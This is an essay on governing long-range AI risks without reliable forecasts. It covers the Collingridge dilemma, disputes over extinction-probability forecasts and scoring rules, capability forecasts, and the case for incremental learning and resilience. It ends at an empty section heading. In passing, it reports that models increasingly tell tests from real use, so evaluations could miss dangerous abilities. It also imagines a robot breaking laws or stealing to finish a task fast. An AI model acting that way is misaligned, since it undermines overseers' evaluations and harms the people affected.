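# Governing long-range AI risks without reliable forecasts or timely feedback

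## Why AI risks far ahead are hard to govern

A long-range risk is a possible harm whose main effects lie years ahead or build up over years. Researchers associate some such risks with artificial intelligence (AI). For example, people might lose control of systems much more capable than today's, or might slowly lose the habit of thinking problems through for themselves. Governments and AI developers have to decide now how to treat these risks when they pass laws or choose which systems to build and release. They have no reliable forecasts, and evidence of a mistake may reach them too late to be useful. This problem is older than AI, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from earlier work on controlling technology and on long-term planning.

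### The correction cycle

Ordinary regulation relies on a cycle of four steps. A company releases a product or a regulator passes a rule, people observe the results, investigators diagnose the cause of any problem, and the company or regulator corrects it. The cycle can work even when they know little at the start, because they don't have to be right the first time.

Civil aviation has nearly everything needed to act, observe the results, diagnose problems and correct them. Airlines can act with some confidence because engineers build several layers of redundancy into aircraft, procedures and training, so a single failure seldom causes a crash. They can observe because they track the many failures that kill nobody, and they learn more from these than from the rare disasters. Diagnosis is easier because designs are highly standardised, so a crack in one wing can alert engineers to a possible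 problem in every aircraft of that type. Correction is feasible because competent organisations run the system and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules on principle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage the hazards of innovation, groups aviation with civilian nuclear power as a case in which strong control made up for weak knowledge. It also cautions that after a significant innovation, operators understand the system less well until they gather new experience, and that where disasters are very improbable, a few decades without one may be weak evidence of safety.

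People can avoid a harmful error through foresight, by knowing of the harm before they act, or through feedback, by discovering it afterwards and changing course. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, similarly distinguishes controlling a technology by early prediction from controlling it by reacting to consequences as they unfold. Both methods work only if someone knows that the technology does or will do harm and someone can still change it.

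Long-range AI risks are hard to foresee because "AI" covers many different capabilities whose dangers depend heavily on how people use them, and because AI forecasters have a mixed record. Feedback is also weak, since the main effects arrive late and the substitutes for real experience are poor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Problems are also hard to diagnose because researchers still understand little about how these models work internally.

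### Uncertainty, delay and irreversibility

A risk is calculable when people can work out its probability from records or from a model they trust. For example, a developer can ask a chatbot 10,000 factual questions, count how often it invents an answer, and estimate how often it will do so on similar questions. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk from uncertainty, where probabilities can't be calculated this way.

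Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, on the model that would give those probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. The usual definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes for the research organisation RAND, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reproduces it in a discussion of AI. The course of AI up to 2030 is an example. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They present four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

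*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* argues against handling this kind of ignorance by marking every estimate down, say by half, because the possibilities an analyst has missed may not be distributed like the ones already on the list, so the right discount is unknown. More research can narrow the range, but it does not always help, because it can also turn up processes that nobody had thought to include.

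Feedback delay is the time between an action and when someone who can correct it sees its effects. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. A school system that encourages pupils to lean on these tools may not learn how this affected their reasoning until they are adults, and by then several more year groups will have had the same schooling. A teacher who notices the change in the first term does not shorten the delay if they have no say over policy.

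An irreversible step is a decision that nobody can undo without unacceptable loss once its effects are known. The clearest AI example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. They also credit open-weight models with significant research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with fewer resources. These benefits are part of the reason developers keep releasing weights.

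### How different harms give warning

Writers on extreme AI risk have mostly had a sudden catastrophe in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a representative of this view. Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, excluding a series of smaller events that add up to something terrible. Any useful warning of a sudden catastrophe has to come beforehand, from near misses, laboratory tests or theory, because although much could be learned from the event itself, there may be nobody in a position to use it.

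*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts this with an "accumulative" route, in which lesser harms, which people usually treat as AI ethics issues, build up until they pass a critical threshold. Evidence of these harms is plentiful from the start, but each piece looks like an ordinary social problem that deserves attention without justifying drastic measures. The threshold may also have no visible marker.

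Early signs of a lasting concentration of power would probably be visible, but they might be mistaken for commercial success or efficient administration. The AI developer Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), describes a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and notes that a government could use the same productivity to monitor whole populations. Even prompt feedback would be useless if the people who received it had already lost the power to act on it.

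### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the general problem. He wrote that while a technology is young and people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

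His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is very hard. In Croy's account of the argument, this is partly because other technologies grow up around an established one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on politics, since a widely used technology creates groups with an interest in keeping it as it is.

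Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he looked for ways to keep technology controllable instead. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does only small damage, which they can soon repair. He also advised keeping several technical options open, and he accepted that all this flexibility would be expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell how expensive. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution from cars, it was equally impossible to estimate the cost of monitoring for it. Deciding how much to spend on correctability therefore requires some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Croy settles for a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. He also observes that most technologies fall somewhere between total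 ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

History partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how industrial democracies let millions of polluting cars onto the road and later cleaned them up. They could do this because scientists already understood the flows of material and energy through which the harm spread, even where the machines were new. But the article counts late control as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime. It also lists AI among the technologies that are especially hard to govern, because their risks are too varied, and depend too much on human reactions, for anyone to write well-targeted rules in advance. The Collingridge dilemma is thus a tendency that societies have often overcome, but AI lacks several of the conditions under which they did so.

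*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma arises for AI because it is continuously deployed in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise a problem only after significant harm. Legal scholars also describe a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technical change. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), generative AI has already followed this pattern, as many risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use.

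### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers on AI now more often speak of an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dilemma arises because AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Acting too early, they write, "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", whereas waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to grave harm. Collingridge's problem therefore applies to regulation as well as to technology, since people can come to depend on a bad rule and defend it, just as they can with a bad technology.

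The evidence is also stronger for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues call the empirical evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, which include most long-range risks, they have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability), attempts to manage this dilemma. It argues that developers cannot simply "observe and mitigate" when the harm would be severe, but that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, which may show that the worry was unfounded. Deferral is safe only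 if safety research speeds up in parallel, so that researchers can still anticipate the deferred risks, which the agenda explicitly assumes. If that research lagged, deferring a risk would amount to observing and mitigating.

### How fast the ground is moving

How much delay matters depends on how quickly AI changes. A common measure is the length of task that a model can complete on its own, counted in the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for cybersecurity tasks, at a success rate of 80%. AISI's estimate the previous November had been eight months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the newer trend. For software tasks,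 AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic also gives roughly four months, compared with seven on the earlier trend. Its models went from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and a law that took two years to draft and pass would come into force when models could complete tasks 64 times longer than at the start.

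These figures measure performance on test tasks and are weak evidence about harm. AISI states that they do not show how the pace will develop, when AI will reach any particular level of ability, or how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world. AISI also had little data at the top of the scale, with only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them despite a cap on computing effort that lowers their scores. Anthropic acknowledges that the curve may flatten for lack of a new idea, or of chips and electricity, though it thinks this unlikely. A government can conclude from these figures that its information about AI goes out of date within months, but it cannot use them to predict when any danger will arrive.

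### Five answers

People who accept most of this diagnosis still disagree about what to do, and they propose five main approaches. Some would let society learn from using AI and focus on resilience, the capacity to absorb, contain and recover from unforeseen harms. Others favour staged release, in which a developer makes a system available in steps and uses the results of each step to decide whether and how to take the next. Advocates of if-then commitments want developers and governments to promise specific measures in advance if specific warning signs appear, such as an AI system reaching a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are due. Supporters of precaution would restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because the harm could be grave or irreversible. Analysts in the tradition of Lempert and colleagues look for robust policies,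 which perform acceptably across many plausible futures even if they are not the best choice in any of them.

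## How far forecasts of AI risk can be trusted

If forecasts of AI risk were reliable, governments could weigh an AI system's expected harm against its expected benefit, much as they do for road schemes and flood defences, and advocates of the five approaches would disagree far less. Some forecasters estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a certain date. Nobody can check these estimates before that date, or at all if extinction occurs. Others forecast when AI will reach a particular level of ability, and they often learn within a year or two whether they were right.

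### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard estimates of the probability of extinction. They start from the principle that, to act legitimately, a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If the reason is a probability, the forecaster must be able to justify it. People who would lose from a ban on open-weight models, for example, could fairly ask where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify such a number, and they think none works for AI extinction.

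Forecasters can base an estimate on similar past cases, as car insurers do when they price a policy from the accident records of similar drivers. Changing which drivers count as similar might change the insurers' estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases, or "reference class". Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these reveal little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no exact precedent either, but it resembled other failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements.

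A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests then help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Similar attempts for AI use weaker assumptions, such as that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and they do not address loss of control.

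The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard an extinction probability as a guess if no cases or theory support it. They suspect that these guesses run too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions. That is a fair way to test the case for restrictions, but it cannot show that the true risk is small.

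### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence of disagreement from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on threats to humanity. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasoning, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so they paid participants partly for predicting what other participants would say.

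These were the estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

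Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. Two other results fit that explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

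In a follow-up, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the near-term questions whose answers would change their minds most. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite FRI's finding that many of these disagreements came from differences in worldview beyond AI.

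The group medians also depend on who took part. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI extinction is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The form of the question may matter even more. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public gave estimates roughly a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants would be less suggestible because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large enough to erase the difference between the two medians.

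### What a track record can prove

A forecaster who cannot justify a number might still earn trust by having been right before. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that experts and superforecasters had done almost equally well on these questions, and that participants' accuracy on them had no significant correlation with the size of their long-term risk estimates. So far, the tournament gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

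Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a longer track record would not show whether forecasts of AI risk can be trusted, because the usual scoring rules hardly penalise a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

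Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better average under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

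These enormous figures depend on F and G predicting different events. Each gets some lucky and some unlucky outcomes, and the resulting noise hides G's small error. But forecasters in a tournament can answer the same questions. The essay does not work out that case, so the arithmetic in the next three paragraphs is not Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01 here. On a question with a true probability p below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is about ε − p − p ln(ε/p). Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which F and G say the same thing, the advantage is about ε²/4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4, because questions on which they agree add no noise. For F to have a 95% chance of leading after N questions, F's expected lead must equal 1.645 standard deviations:

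Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √(Nε²/4), which gives N ≈ 10.8/ε².

With ε = 0.01, that is about 108,000 questions, of which about 1,080 concern events with a true probability below 1%. Only about five of those events would happen, which is too few for the bell-curve approximation behind the 1.645 to be accurate. Counting the events directly raises the requirement to nearly 140,000 questions. The Brier requirement falls from a trillion to around 100,000. But for forecasters who answer different questions, the essay's estimate of 100 million is too low because it leaves out constant factors. Including them raises it to about two billion.

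Asking the same questions therefore cuts the number needed under the logarithmic score by a factor of more than 10,000. An organiser who could identify the rare events in advance would need only about 1,400 of them, since F and G agree on everything else. Larger exaggerations can be detected sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If that forecaster gave 1% to 300 independent events and none happened, the estimates would look doubtful, because if they were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening.

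Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that exaggeration of rare risks is "empirically undetectable" is thus too strong in general, since insurers might well assemble 1,400 rare events. Their conclusion holds for AI extinction, but mainly because extinction has no reference class. It is a single event, so the evidence would have to come from other rare events, and skill at predicting floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI.

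Track records can also make people who ignore rare risks look better than they are. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Sempere gives the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, forecasters who say 2% have a worse record than those who say almost zero, and there is an 82% chance that a decade will pass without it. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the opposite incentive. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to state the higher end of the range. Which incentive is stronger depends on how long forecasts are scored and whether the rare event has happened yet.

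### Forecasts of capabilities and dates

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, can be useful because these arrive often enough for people to learn who predicts them well. But they warn that a milestone may not mean what it appears to mean. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

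Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about milestones of this kind. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. FRI reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They forecast at least 30 times as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as occurred, so a general tendency to underrate new technology doesn't explain their caution about AI.

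FRI has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, FRI concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress on such tests. But this benchmark provides limited evidence, because, as a reader pointed out, the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

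The panel's next forecast of this kind was also soon out of date. In April and May 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

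These misses are correlated. Many AI abilities improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates the general pace will be wrong about mathematics, programming and much else. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that some forecasting experts therefore treat the record since 2022 as one large error, which need not recur. Others suspect that the standard method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start with historical frequencies and adjust them slightly. This may work badly for AI, where a single general idea, such as that models improve predictably as developers make them larger, has predicted more. Nobody can yet tell which group is right. A policymaker who made every forecast date earlier to correct for past errors would be assuming that the method is at fault.

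Predictions of when AI will broadly match people vary much more widely. FRI asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Its definition required a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80% and, if it happens, expects a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's middle year is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, although people often quote that year as the panel's date for AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the panel's earlier questions, about half the variation came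 from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so an average leaves out much of what a policymaker would want to know.

Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question about "rapid" AI progress by 2030. FRI's report presented the result as the probability experts gave to rapid progress, but the question asked what percentage of panel members would later choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely might expect nearly all the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and almost none if it doesn't, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

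The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects faster change than FRI's median expert, instead bases its forecasts on a model. The model originally used METR's measurements of task length to predict when an AI would be so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's expected dates have moved slightly earlier and that its confidence in the model has risen somewhat. Because the model is written down, outsiders can dispute a particular assumption, such as the link between task length and usefulness at work. But the forecasts still depend on that assumption holding beyond the range that anyone has measured.

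AI systems now make forecasts too, which may make forecasting much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a Metaculus contest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who a year earlier had thought that AI could not compete with the best people, now considers it close. But Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. One example it gives is the 5% chance they assigned in summer 2026 to AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

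### Evidence on forecasts over decades

Most of this forecasting record covers periods of three years or less, and long-range AI risks lie further off. Older long-range predictions are of limited help because many were too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody still measures the relevant quantity when the forecast comes due.

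The best direct evidence comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects in which change is rare, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts, but not equally in every subject.

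Sempere notes that the experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But low scores are easier to get when the events are rare. If 7.5% of the events in a set happened, a forecaster who answered 7.5% to every question would also score about 0.07 without knowing anything about the individual cases. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led this research, was much more pessimistic in his 2015 book *Superforecasting*, which Sempere quotes. He wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that the experts in his earlier work had approached chance accuracy after about five years.

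AI is harder to forecast than the subjects Tetlock and colleagues chose, which change slowly, whereas AI ability has been changing within months. The finding about nuclear proliferation offers some hope for forecasts on narrow questions where specialists understand the physical and political obstacles, such as how many countries will be able to train the most capable models, but little hope for forecasts of how people would fare alongside machines more capable than themselves.

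### What uncertain forecasts can still do

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer measures that help even if the extinction risk is negligible. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone of the essay's claim that they are likely to increase the risk. The reader agreed with testing whether a policy helps if the risk is negligible, but also wanted to test whether it helps if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. A government could adopt this principle without believing that the risk is low.

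Another objection is that a policymaker who refuses to state a probability still acts as though they had one. If a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, it pays for itself on average when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A government that weighs costs and benefits this way and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has written down a figure. Stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the precision is false, and that officials will read 1% as "negligible" or "alarming" according to temperament. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%.

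A range can avoid some of this false precision. If credible estimates of the disaster in the example ran from 0.4% to 3%, the safeguard would be worth buying at either end, so officials would not need to settle the disagreement. If the safeguard cost $5 billion, it would pay for itself only above 1%, and the decision would depend on which estimates were right. Ranges therefore help most with cheap measures. They help less when they extend almost to zero, as the superforecasters' estimates of extinction do. Analysts who look for robust policies try to choose without relying on probabilities. The calculation also fails if extinction counts as an unlimited loss, because any probability above zero would then justify any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

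Sempere has many doubts about forecasting but advises against giving it up. Scenario planning, one alternative, may depend even more on its users knowing roughly what is coming, and may give them no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong. He would prefer forecasters to work on particular decisions. A startup founder can use an estimate of their chance of success to choose between the company and a job, but many AI questions, such as how many papers researchers will publish on a topic by 2030, don't bear on any choice.

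Policymakers usually need to know how much a given measure would change the risk. A single probability of extinction is not enough to work this out, because it already includes an unstated guess about what governments and developers will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that this guess is especially hard to remove for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable to sell them, so there is no clear baseline in which nobody works on safety. Forecasters can instead estimate the risk twice, once assuming a measure passes and once assuming it fails, but the answers can mislead if whatever causes the measure to pass also affects the risk. For example, a government might pass a strict law because it had just seen a dangerous system, and the law would then be associated with higher risk. AI forecasters could in principle work through many such combinations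 cheaply. But when FRI tested them about a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts the blog consulted still ranked them below the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

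## The case for learning from experience and building resilience

People who cannot foresee a harm can still try to notice it early and repair the damage. Political theorists argued for this approach decades before anyone applied it to AI, first in debates about economic planning and later about health and environmental rules. Their conclusions depend heavily on how large they expected errors to be.

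### Small reforms and visible errors

The philosopher Karl Popper defended "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and compares the results with what they expected. Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Every reform has unintended effects. A government can often trace them to their cause if it has changed one thing, but not if it has changed everything at once. A utopian government also has a motive to silence people who complain about the plan, and so loses reports it could have learned from.

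Popper assumed that a mistake in a single institution does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. That assumption is reasonable for governments, because they choose how large a reform to attempt. It is less obvious for AI, since a company that releases a popular model may change schools, offices and courts at once without anyone having chosen a reform that large.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a similar defence of everyday administration in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He observed that officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one, and expect to return to the problem. Because each change resembles earlier ones, they have some idea of what it will do and can often correct a mistake quickly. Textbooks told officials to rank their goals, list every option and work out the consequences of each, which nobody has the time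 or knowledge to do. Lindblom also relied on there being many agencies and interest groups, so that if one agency overlooks a harm, another agency or group will probably object.

Lindblom assumed that errors would be small because the steps were small. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this approach works only where present policies are broadly satisfactory, the problem is fairly stable, and the means of dealing with it are fairly stable too. AI makes the last two conditions hard to meet, because the length of task it can complete has recently doubled about every four months.

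### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied this thinking to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear. He mainly criticized "trial without error", the rule that people must show something is safe before they try it. People discover many harms only through trials, and the same thing often both causes and prevents harm, as when a vaccine injures a few people and protects millions. Stopping every risky trial therefore also stops many improvements in safety.

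Wildavsky also argued that guarding against every imagined danger uses up the resources needed to meet real ones. Suppose a health agency has $100 million and a list of 50 possible epidemics. It could spend $2 million on each, but would then have nothing left for an unlisted disease. Spending the money on laboratories, nurses and spare hospital beds instead would help against most of the 50 and probably against the unlisted disease. But some dangers need a specific defence, such as a vaccine, that general capacity cannot replace at short notice. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know a safe remedy.

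He thought wealth was the most general form of resilience, and pointed out that people in richer societies live longer. This is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, because rich societies spend much of their wealth on anticipation, including sewers, vaccination and building codes.

Wildavsky allowed for larger errors than Popper or Lindblom did. He accepted that parts of a system would fail, sometimes badly, as long as the rest survived with enough money and knowledge to recover.

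### Why AI might spread slowly enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the main advocates of this approach for AI. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities, and set out an alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through slow adoption.

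Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains depended on redesigning buildings around production lines and retraining workers. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

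Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organisations use software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals learned one reason for caution when a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in use. It had done well in tests by Epic, the software company that sold it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

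This slowness would let society learn. An AI system has to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so people should discover its faults while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a user telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Society can also learn from larger failures. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

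Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that experience does not always show how harmful a technology is. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records lost licences or market share, partly because it is easy to tell when a car has hit someone. Social media companies faced much weaker pressure because researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. For uses that resemble social media, slow adoption gives researchers more time to look for harm but does not make their findings clearer.

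By May 2026 the economic part of this argument was holding up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, because US unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable to automation. He disagreed with them about safety.

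### Defences outside the model

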